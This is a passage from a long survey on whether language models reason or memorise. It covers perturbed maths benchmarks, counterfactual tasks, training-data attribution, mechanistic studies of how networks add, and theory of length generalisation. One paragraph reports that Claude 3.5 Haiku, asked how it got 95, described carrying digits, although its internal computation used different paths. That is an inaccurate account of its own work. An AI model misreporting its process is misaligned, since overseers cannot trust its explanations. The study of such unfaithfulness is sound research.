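Mirzadeh and colleagues read the drop from the first column to the second as a sign of contamination, and suggest that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. The stronger models in the table give this little support. GPT-4o loses nothing when the numbers change, and o1-mini gains slightly. (The full table in the paper needs some caution too. Five base models have exactly the same scores on the new problems as their instruction-tuned versions, so some rows are probably copies.)

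The statistics are also weak. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% over the 50 new sets, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points across sets. Its 88% on the originals is 1.7 standard deviations above that average, which is a little unusual. But Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the 88% as exact, although it rests on just 100 answers, and compares the gap with the uncertainty in the average, which is only about half a point. This makes the gap look enormous. They acknowledge in an appendix that the differences are not significant under a different test, which other researchers consider more suitable.

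Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models with a method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change. The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had written, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. In the end, only two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, seemed to rely purely on learned patterns. All 20 models are old and have fewer than 30 billion weights, so the correction applies to the 2024 claim and not to current systems.

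Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine the irrelevant remarks, which had by far the largest effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The models did the arithmetic correctly but chose the wrong calculations, probably because they relied on a heuristic that every number in a school problem has a purpose. That heuristic is almost always right for real school problems, and in some models it was hard to override. Llama3-8B did no better when the prompt contained eight worked examples of other problems whose correct solutions ignored an irrelevant remark. But o1-preview solved 77% of the problems with such remarks, so Mirzadeh and colleagues' conclusion about language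 models in general was too strong even in 2024.

### Harder, or only less familiar?

A changed task may be harder than the original, and Wu and colleagues admit that this is difficult to rule out. Base 11 has one more digit than base 10, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. A musician asked for a note in an unusual key may first find it in the usual key and then convert it, which adds a step.

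The best control compares two tasks where the less familiar one should be easier. A shift of 2 can't be much harder than a shift of 3, yet GPT-4 scored 2% on the first and 76% on the second. Base 16 has more unfamiliar digits than base 11, but GPT-4 did better in base 16. In the map task, Google's PaLM-2 scored 91% with the compass turned round and 84% with it the right way up, so turning the compass doesn't in itself make the task ten times as hard. The logic and chess tasks have no such control, and the harder versions of the GSM8K problems are harder in themselves.

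People also make mistakes when the rules change, so a model's mistakes need not mean that it was reciting. Wu and colleagues reply with the hypothesis that people can generalise to new rules if they have enough time, but they did not test anyone. More time would not fix every human error. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an experiment in which 70 people answered simple questions, such as where Chicago is if Ali faces it and then turns right. When they were asked the same questions again later, their answers were moderately consistent with their first ones. A fair comparison would give people and models the same changed tasks with generous limits on time and tokens.

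The hardest objection to answer is that a model whose accuracy drops may still be following a real but imperfect procedure. Someone adding on paper follows a general method but also relies on memorised facts, such as 7 + 5 = 12. In base nine the method still works, but the person has to work out those facts again and could make a mistake each time.

GPT-4's scores on longer sums help to test this. The figures are percentages, again with step-by-step prompts and no worked examples.

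| Digits in each number | Base nine | Base ten | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 74.0 |
| 3 | 32.2 | 87.1 | 33.2 |
| 4 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 9.1 |

Wu and colleagues take the slow decline in base ten as a sign of memorisation, because looking up an answer is no harder for a long sum than for a short one. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and only 8,100 of two-digit numbers, so a memorised table should cover a much smaller share of the longer sums. A model that scores 83% on four-digit sums seems more likely to be using a procedure or a good set of heuristics.

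The base-nine results roughly fit a general method with frequent slips. If GPT-4 got each digit right 62% of the time, it would get 38% of two-digit sums and 15% of four-digit sums right, close to what it scored. In base 16, a similar calculation predicts 55% on four-digit sums, but GPT-4 scored 9%, so something besides independent slips went wrong.

With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base nine and from 60.2% to 99.9% in base eight. Base nine has 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and 16 examples can give the answers to only a few of them. GPT-4 must have been computing most of its answers with a method it could adapt to a new base after seeing examples. Wu and colleagues emphasise the gap that remained in base nine. That gap is real, but the size of the improvement is good evidence that GPT-4 was not only reciting.

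Changed tasks also become less useful as tests over time. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes a dataset of sums in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. Once such data is public, later models may train on it, and a high score in base 9 may then be no more informative than one in base 10.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Another approach is to look for the documents in the training data that a particular answer depends on. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) did this with influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a given document had more or less weight in training. Retraining the model without each document would take far too much computation.

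When a model recalled a fact, the most influential documents often contained that fact. When it solved a simple mathematical problem, the most influential documents tended to show a method, such as a formula or code for solving problems of the same kind, and usually did not contain the answer. A document that helped with one problem often helped with others of its type.

This result fits the idea that a model learns something reusable from worked methods, and it is evidence against the idea that a model answers mathematical questions by finding a stored copy. It doesn't show that the model follows the whole method, because a document that demonstrates a formula could equally strengthen several heuristics that approximate it. Distinguishing these possibilities requires evidence from inside the network. Influence functions are also approximations, and Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample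 of the training data, so they could have missed documents that contain an answer.

### Variants and rare languages in 2026

Current models have almost no trouble with elementary questions on a single attempt. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they get such questions right every time. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family consists of an original and three variants with different wording, objects or layout. Eight of the families require a model to manipulate symbols strictly by a rule and ignore their meaning.

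The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Requiring several right answers in a row would by itself produce much of this gap. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The family score therefore measures reliability, and a low score doesn't show that a model knew the original question but failed to apply its method to a variant. The questions also aren't a random sample of easy ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept only originals that at least one of five earlier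 models had got wrong. Questions about what is in a picture, which have little to do with following rules, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The best models therefore made few errors on text questions, where memorised answers might explain the errors.

Models do much worse in programming languages that hardly anyone uses. *EsoLang-Bench* (March 2026) takes 80 problems that models solve perfectly in mainstream languages and tests whether they can solve them in five obscure ones. All five are Turing-complete, but GitHub, the largest public store of code, contains 340 to 60,000 times as much Python, depending on the language. The highest score was 11.2%. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points.

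Difficulty is a serious confound here. Brainfuck, one of the five, has eight single-character commands and a row of memory cells. Adding two numbers, which a Python programmer writes as a + b, takes the program [->+<], which subtracts one from the current cell, moves right, adds one there, moves back, and repeats until the first cell is empty. If the cells hold 3 and 5, three rounds leave 0 and 8. Even programs that are short in Python become long and easy to get wrong, so a good Python programmer would also do much worse in Brainfuck.

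The type of error depended on how rare the language was. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two more common languages, most failures were logic errors in valid programs. In the three rarest, most programs did not compile. A model that can't write valid code in a language has not mastered its rules, and Wu and colleagues' comprehension check was meant to exclude such cases. The results for the rarest languages therefore show how much models depend on having seen a language before, but they are poor evidence about whether a model has a general procedure for solving the problems.

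Scores on unfamiliar problems also depend on how many tokens a model uses to solve them. *A2RBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini solved 33% of 108 abstract puzzles, while the newer GPT-5.4-mini solved 11% and used less than half as many tokens. A comparison between familiar and changed tasks is therefore fair only if the model can use enough tokens to work out answers it can no longer recall.

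## How trained networks add and multiply

GPT-4's scores in base nine are consistent with a general method applied with frequent errors, but a good set of heuristics could produce similar scores. To tell the two apart, researchers examine how a network computes its answers. With an open model, they can read every number it computes. These numbers, called activations, are unlabeled, and Llama3-8B produces more than 400,000 of them for each token.

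### Reading and altering activations

To test whether a network computes the last digit of a sum separately from the rest, researchers usually first train a probe, a small separate model that predicts this digit from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also alter the activations and check whether the answer changes as predicted.

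Activation patching replaces some of a model's internal values with values from a run on another problem. Nikankin and colleagues used this method to find the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic before examining individual neurons. They ran the model on 226 − 68 but replaced the output of one part with its output for 21 + 17. If that part matters, the replacement makes 158 less probable and 38 more probable. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. When the researchers fixed everything outside this circuit at its average value, the model kept 96% of its performance.

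### Networks that memorise first and generalise later

The clearest results come from small networks trained on a single task, usually addition modulo a prime number. To add modulo 7, one adds as usual and keeps the remainder after dividing by 7, so 5 + 4 = 9 becomes 2.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained transformers with about 400,000 weights on tables of arithmetic operations modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the data indicated that 12 comes after 11. Each network was trained on part of a table and tested on the rest. A network trained on half of the division table was nearly perfect on that half within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

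The delay was long only when the network had barely enough data. With larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen problems rose more or less together. For some operations, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the networks memorised the training examples but never generalised, even when trained on 95% of the table.

### Adding with angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks had learned. The network was a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After about 10,000 passes through this data, it also got nearly all the other pairs right.

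The network turns numbers into angles. To add modulo 7, it divides a circle into seven steps of 51.4° and gives the number *n* an angle of *n* steps. The angle for 5 is 257.1° and the angle for 4 is 205.7°. Their sum, 462.9°, is one full turn plus 102.9°, the angle for 2. A full turn is seven steps, so going past it subtracts 7 automatically.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, so it can't add two angles directly. It relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

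$$\cos(A+B)=\cos A\cos B-\sin A\sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B)=\sin A\cos B+\cos A\sin B$$

For 5 and 4, the first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°.

Each possible answer *c*, with angle *C*, then gets the score cos(*A* + *B* − *C*), which is 1 if *C* matches *A* + *B* and lower if it doesn't. The network repeats this calculation at other speeds, at which the numbers go round the circle several times, and adds up the scores. These are the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7.

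| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single speed | −0.22 | 0.62 | **1** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Double speed | −0.90 | −0.22 | **1** | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | **2** | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding the second speed increases the lead of the right answer from 0.38 to 1.60. Using more than one speed matters much more modulo 113, where at any single speed some wrong answer scores 0.998. The trained network used five speeds, at which the numbers go round the circle 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times.

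### Evidence for the angle method

Nanda and colleagues found these five frequencies throughout the network. In each of 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained at least 85% of the variation. Certain combinations of neurons closely followed the cosine and sine of the sum, as the two identities require.

They then removed parts of the calculation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output clearly increased the loss, a measure of error. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. The network's method uses ten directions in the space of activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing those ten raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

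A stored table of answers would not depend on five waves in this way. The researchers also tested every pair outside the training set, which is impossible for ordinary addition. This is very strong evidence that the network learned a procedure, though the procedure covers only 12,769 problems. The network has no symbol for a number above 112, and it would need new training to use a different modulus.

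Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could track how it developed during training. The network memorised its training problems in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the angle method gradually formed in the weights, while accuracy on new problems stayed low. Only then did that accuracy rise sharply, as the memorised answers faded.

They attribute the switch to weight decay, a training rule that pulls every weight towards zero. The angle method solves the task with smaller weights than a stored table does, so weight decay favours it. Their networks did not generalise without weight decay or something similar. The network of Power and colleagues that took nearly a million steps had no weight decay, but the randomness of its training batches may have had a similar effect.

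Other networks trained on the same task can learn other methods. Researchers call the method above "clock". *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) mentions another, called "pizza", and notes that one network can contain several methods at once. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings alone can change the method a network learns. Using waves is common, however. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric method in a network whose inputs and outputs are pictures of numbers.

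### Number circles in language models

Language models learn addition from ordinary text, along with everything else. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the angle method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its position on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and on a straight line that tracks its size. For 36 + 59, adding the angles gives the following:

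| Circle repeats every | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The line then distinguishes 95 from 195.

To test whether GPT-J uses these circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the activations for that number with values calculated from the circles and the line for the right number. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the model's real activations for the right number and 3.1 when they used a polynomial curve with as many terms. Layers 14 to 18 build the circles for the sum, and later layers convert them into an answer.

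Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the model combines the two sets of angles to do the addition, and only suppose that it uses the trigonometric identities. The paper's title is therefore slightly stronger than their evidence. The circles for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, which got 98% of the sums right, than in GPT-J, which got 80.5% right. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses additional or modified methods.

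Representing numbers only along a line would be simpler, but small errors would make the sums wrong. Adding with a line that closely fit GPT-J's representations of numbers gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of the sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers to addition problems, 46% were too low by exactly 10 and 28% were too high by exactly 10. Missed carries do not appear to explain the low answers, which were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace both kinds of error to the later layers, where many neurons promote numbers spaced 10 apart. When the right answer is 95, these neurons also promote 85 and 105.

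### Are the circles heuristics?

Nikankin and colleagues had also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B and concluded that language models do arithmetic with "a bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent algorithm. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to a heuristic.

Much of the evidence is compatible with both accounts. For example, a neuron that responds to even numbers counts as a heuristic in one account and as part of the circle that repeats every 2 in the other. The angle method also combines partial rules, because each circle only narrows down the answer, and the right number is the one with the highest total score. The accounts differ on whether the model first builds a representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it, or whether many separate rules each support certain answers directly. For GPT-J, the patching results favour an intermediate representation of the sum.

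Nikankin and colleagues' account of errors is also consistent with the idea that models represent numbers on circles. The problems that the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. The researchers had expected the model to fail on problems to which few of its heuristics applied. GPT-J's errors of exactly 10 are what one would expect if the right answer had too small a lead over numbers with the same last digit.

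They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training and saw the heuristics accumulate gradually, without the switch from memorizing answers to using a general method that occurs in grokking. But they started at the earliest saved version that was good at arithmetic, so they would have missed any earlier switch.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar split in how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. For 36 + 59, one path through the model estimates that the answer is near 92, and another works out from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

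The two paths match the slow and fast circles in GPT-J well, and they suggest how an error of exactly 10 could arise. If the estimate were 89 rather than 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85 instead of 95. Claude's exact path uses a small memorised table of single-digit sums, much as people do.

The part that handles 6 and 9 also becomes active in text that contains no explicit sum. For instance, to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, the model adds 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the "6 and 9" part with the part for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the table is a reusable component and not a stored answer to one familiar question.

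When a user asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own method of doing them. Even a convincing explanation of this kind is therefore not evidence for reading 5.

Steps that a model writes before its answer can affect the answer, because the model can read them. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested this by cutting a model's chain of thought short on 100 addition problems. The model got 19% right with two thirds of the text and 89% with all of it. The text clearly mattered, but the model may only have copied the answer, which a complete chain of thought often contains.

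Anthropic's method also has limits. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper, explains that researchers trace the steps in a "replacement model", which replaces the original feed-forward layers with parts that are easier to interpret but only approximate the originals. Anthropic acknowledges that even on short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools.

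### One adder for numbers and months

A general procedure for addition should also work when a question doesn't look like a sum. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. The model represents the months on a circle of twelve, but it doesn't find the answer by moving six steps round that circle.

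They established this by patching activations between tasks. When they inserted the activations that carry the August question's result into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. Inserting activations from 6 + 8 into a question about months made it answer February. A stored list of calendar facts would not contain 14. The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. These neurons fall into groups that each handle one circle, with periods suited to base ten rather than to 7, 12 or 24. These results further support an intermediate sum, this time in the model for which Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence was weakest.

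The separate steps also show where some errors arise. The model often got questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong, yet in 63% of the tests on wrongly answered questions, patching revealed the correct sum, 30 in this example. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. The evidence is incomplete. In some patched sums, the model answered 114 instead of 14. In another experiment, the researchers had to make the circles ten times as strong as normal to change the answers, which suggests that the model also uses information they had not found.

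*Assign and Add* (2026) reports the same kind of sharing in a small network, where one circuit handles sums written with numbers and sums written with variables.

### Carries as a noisy quantity

Llama and GPT-J read a number like 36 as a single token. Long numbers take several tokens, so the model has to handle carries between them. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied these carries in Qwen3-4B, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

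Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry into a column as a continuous quantity,

$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\dots,$$

where *r*₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so for the hundreds column Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

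This procedure would always give the right digit if Φ were exact. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model's estimate of Φ is noisy, which causes errors when Φ is close to a whole number. The model's errors were indeed concentrated there, and they usually changed the digit by one. In the earlier ten-digit examples, the formula gives Φ = 0.999999997 for the first digit of 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,442, and 1.000000002 when the second number ends in 7. These values are too close for a noisy estimate to separate, so the model would behave like the heuristic that uses only the next few columns, even though the formula uses every column.

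Probes could often recover the right digit from the activations when the model was about to write a wrong one, and Wen and colleagues used such signals to correct some of the errors. When an estimate lies close to a threshold, a probe trained on the right answers may place the threshold better than the model does, so the probe's success doesn't necessarily mean that the model had computed the right digit and then failed to use it.

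### Why multiplication is harder to learn

In long multiplication, most digits of the answer depend on many pairs of digits. For 12 × 34, the units are 2 × 4 = 8. The tens are 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds are 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. When both numbers have four digits, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten such products, four directly and six through carries.

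In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on this four-digit task in several ways. When tested, all the models had to answer without writing out any steps, and they wrote the answer's digits from right to left.

| Network | Training | Products right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | Problems and answers only | About 1% |
| 12 layers | Problems and answers only | About 1% |
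| 2 layers | Written steps, gradually removed | 100% |
| 2 layers | Answers, plus predicting a running total | 99% |

The successful network in the third row first trained on examples with all the intermediate steps. At each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens of these steps, until only the problem and the answer remained. By then the network had learned to do the steps internally. Its first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the products at earlier positions in the text. The second layer collects the products needed for the digit the network is about to write.

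The two-layer network trained only on answers still got about 81% of individual digits right. It soon learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right, but never the four in between. Probes for the running total (the products for a digit plus the carry) were much less accurate in this network. When Bai and colleagues also trained a network of the same size to predict this total, it learned to multiply.

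A two-layer network can therefore solve the task with the right weights, but ordinary training did not find them. This is an example of the gap between reading 1 and what trained models do. The limit is not universal, since Bai and colleagues mention an earlier model with two billion weights that reached 95% after fine-tuning.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from writing the numbers in a row. If the products form a two-dimensional grid, as in long multiplication on paper, every step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 weights is enough. This is a fair point about the task, but it doesn't refute Bai and colleagues, because language models read numbers in a row. The grid and local steps also supply much of the method in advance, though less of it than the compiled arithmetic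 units do.

### Between memory and procedure

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that only two kinds of circuit matter in small networks that learn modular addition, those that memorise and those that generalise. The language models don't fit this division well, because Claude's last-digit path looks up memorised sums, while Qwen's carries follow a general formula but fail near a threshold.

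Memory and procedure are better seen as two ends of a range, measured by how many problems each stored item helps to solve. A complete table of sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 has 10,000 entries, and each solves one problem. A table of last digits needs only 100 entries, and each helps with 100 of those problems. School addition reuses the same 100 facts in every column, so they cover numbers of any length. By this measure, the models' methods for two-digit sums are much closer to a procedure than to a table of answers, but nobody has shown that they extend to numbers of any length.

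Evidence from inside a network can rule out some explanations. If changing one part turns 1995 into 1998, as the researchers predicted, the model was not simply recalling the year of that citation. Failing to find a mechanism is much weaker evidence. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* also describes two attempts to control a model's carries by altering its activations. Neither supported a simple account of how the model carries, but according to the paper, this does not show that the model lacks information about carries.

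A successful test does not prove that researchers have found the whole mechanism, or that another network uses the same one. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) finds wave patterns behind modular arithmetic in two artificial languages, but notes that the frequencies or complete circuits may differ between the two languages. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says there is still no unified account of arithmetic in language models.

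The range of problems tested also limits these findings. Nanda and colleagues could check every problem their network can receive, but the numbers in ordinary addition can be any length. Kantamneni and Tegmark stopped at 99 + 99 and found signs that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read one digit at a time might also work differently. To claim that a model has a procedure for numbers of any length, researchers would have to show that it applies the same steps repeatedly and that the steps stay accurate as the numbers get longer.

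## Training on short problems and testing on longer ones

Training a network on short problems and testing it on longer ones shows whether its method depends on length. A network that has learned a procedure for addition should do as well on hundred-digit numbers as on ten-digit ones, while one that relies on stored answers or heuristics should do worse. Researchers call success on problems longer than any in training *length generalisation*.

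A network with a sound method can also fail this test. Many transformers learn a separate vector for each position in the text. If the training examples never exceed 50 tokens, the vector for position 51 keeps its random starting value, which may cause errors there. To prevent this, researchers often start each training example at a random position, so that all the vectors get some training.

### From program traces to scratchpads

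In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained an LSTM with about 2.5 million weights to read a short Python program one character at a time and write its output. One program starts with 8,584, adds 920 eight times, then adds 1,500 and 7,567, and prints 25,011. The network also added nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. But the researchers gave it the correct earlier digits whenever it predicted the next one, and they tested it on problems no longer than those it had trained on, so this accuracy is poor evidence that it learned a general procedure for addition.

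*Neural Turing Machines* (2014) described a network with a separate memory of 128 places, which it learned to read and write. After training on sequences of up to 20 items, it could copy sequences of 50 with very few mistakes, while an LSTM broke down soon after 20. With 120 items, it wrote one item twice, which shifted everything after it by one place. The memory contents showed that it stored each item in the next free place, then returned to the start and read the items back in order, much as a programmer would. It did less well when it had to copy a sequence a given number of times, losing count beyond the ten repetitions used in training.

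In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had transformers write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad", an early form of chain of thought. They fine-tuned language models to add numbers of up to eight digits, then tested them on nine and ten digits. Models trained without the steps failed completely on the longer sums, but among models trained with the steps, larger ones did better. However, *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) found that models of up to about 100 billion weights still generalised poorly after fine-tuning with scratchpads, because they learned patterns that don't apply to longer problems. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt was much more effective. Since then, researchers have concentrated on how to write the steps and on which tasks transformers can generalise to longer problems at all.

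### What training can find

The proofs about Turing machines show that suitable weights exist. For training to find them, the examples must contain enough information to identify the right function, and gradient descent must reach weights that fit the examples. Wei, Chen and Ma addressed the first condition in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation* (2022), proving that the number of examples a transformer needs in order to fit a Turing machine running for *T* steps grows only with a power of log *T*. Their proof assumes that training finds the best fit, and they leave open whether it does.

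Malach's *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) proves a result that covers training, but for a much simpler model than a transformer. A linear next-token predictor scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the earlier tokens and picks the one with the highest score. It can't compute in one step whether two bits *x* and *y* differ, but it can with one intermediate token. It first writes *a* = 1 if *x* + *y* is at least 2, and *a* = 0 otherwise. It then writes 1 if *x* + *y* − 2*a* is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. If both bits are 1, then *a* = 1 and *x* + *y* − 2*a* = 0, so the answer is 0. As in Li, Liu and colleagues' construction, each written token can act as one gate of a circuit, so a long enough chain can carry out any Turing machine's computation on inputs of a given length.

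Malach proved that a linear predictor can efficiently learn a good approximation of any function a Turing machine computes efficiently, given the right set of step-by-step texts for that function. Learning is easy because the texts contain the right answer to every small step. No method can efficiently learn all such functions from inputs and final answers alone.

The theorem assumes that someone who already has the algorithm has written out every step in the training data, whereas ordinary text leaves most steps out. It also fixes the length of the input and the number of steps, and gives the predictor separate weights for each position in the output, so it offers no guarantee for longer inputs. Malach trained a network with 775 million weights and no attention on fully worked multiplications of four-digit numbers. It got 96.9% of unseen products right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4, but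 this experiment didn't test longer problems than those in training either.

### The globality barrier

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, studied what happens when the data contains no steps. In their cycle task, a list of arrows forms either one large ring or two small ones, and the network has to decide whether two points are in the same ring. For example, the list might be

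a→x, n→y, q→a, t→n, y→t, x→q

and the question whether a path leads from a to t. Following the arrows from a gives x, then q, then a again, so the answer is no.

Any two of these six arrows are equally likely to appear in either kind of list, so they give no clue to the answer. With rings of *n* points, the same is true of any *n* − 1 arrows. Abbe and colleagues define the *globality degree* of a task as the smallest number of input tokens that, combined with how often each token occurs, give a usable hint about the answer. They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing only if this number stays constant as the input grows. For a variant of the cycle task with one ring or three, they prove that a transformer can't efficiently learn to do better than guessing, assuming random starting weights and a form of gradient descent with limited precision. In practice,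 a model with 10 million weights failed to learn the original task in 100,000 training steps once the small rings had seven points.

Giving a model room for a chain of thought doesn't help unless the training data shows what to write there. Abbe and colleagues also proved this for the variant. Training on the path itself (a, x, q, a) makes the task easy, because each new token depends on only a few others. But a model trained on six-step paths failed on twelve-step paths, because it had learned the length of the training paths along with the steps.

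To correct this, Abbe and colleagues hid all the earlier steps except the latest one, so that the model's input has the same form at the sixth step as at the sixtieth. The model then handled the longer paths. With the same change, networks generalised from 30 bits to between 50 and 55 when checking whether the number of 1s is even (the parity task), and from 10 digits to 18 in addition. With a less natural way of writing the numbers, they generalised from 4 digits to 26 in addition. MAKER similarly restricts its model's input, using software to supply only the current position of the discs.

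### Programs that only count

RASP, the programming language that Tracr compiles into weights, allows more arithmetic with positions than real transformers learn to do. Theorists therefore use a restricted variant called C-RASP, in which a program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add and subtract such counts, and compare them. For example, one program can check whether any number of brackets balance by verifying that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the two counts are equal at the end. An extended version of C-RASP can also look at tokens a fixed short distance back.

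Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, connect these programs to learning. They imagine a learner that, for each length *n*, picks a transformer that gives the right answer for every input up to length *n*/2 and is close to the simplest one that does so. Simplicity means few layers and heads, small weights, low precision and little attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program can solve the task, the chosen transformer gives the right answer for all inputs up to length *n*, for all sufficiently large *n*.

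The theorem doesn't specify how large *n* must be, and *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) notes that no general method can compute it. But C-RASP predicts the behaviour of real networks well. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), networks trained on strings of up to 200 symbols kept high accuracy up to 500 when a C-RASP program existed for the task, and steadily lost accuracy when none did. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) lists parity and finding the most recent value in a log as two simple tasks that have no such program.

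### Why written steps are not enough

The results above concern networks that answer without writing intermediate steps. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied what the idealised learner can do when it uses a chain of thought. They proved that with a fixed vocabulary and a standard position encoding, length generalisation can be guaranteed only for problems in TC0, however many steps the model writes.

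The proof uses the fact that everything a C-RASP program writes depends only on the last few tokens and a fixed number of counts. Suppose a program uses three counts on an input of 1,000 bits. Each count lies between 0 and 1,000, so there are about a billion combinations, compared with 2^1,000 possible inputs. Two inputs with the same counts and the same last few tokens lead to the same chain of thought and the same answer. A TC0 circuit can therefore compute the counts and look up the final answer in a table, without working through the chain of thought.

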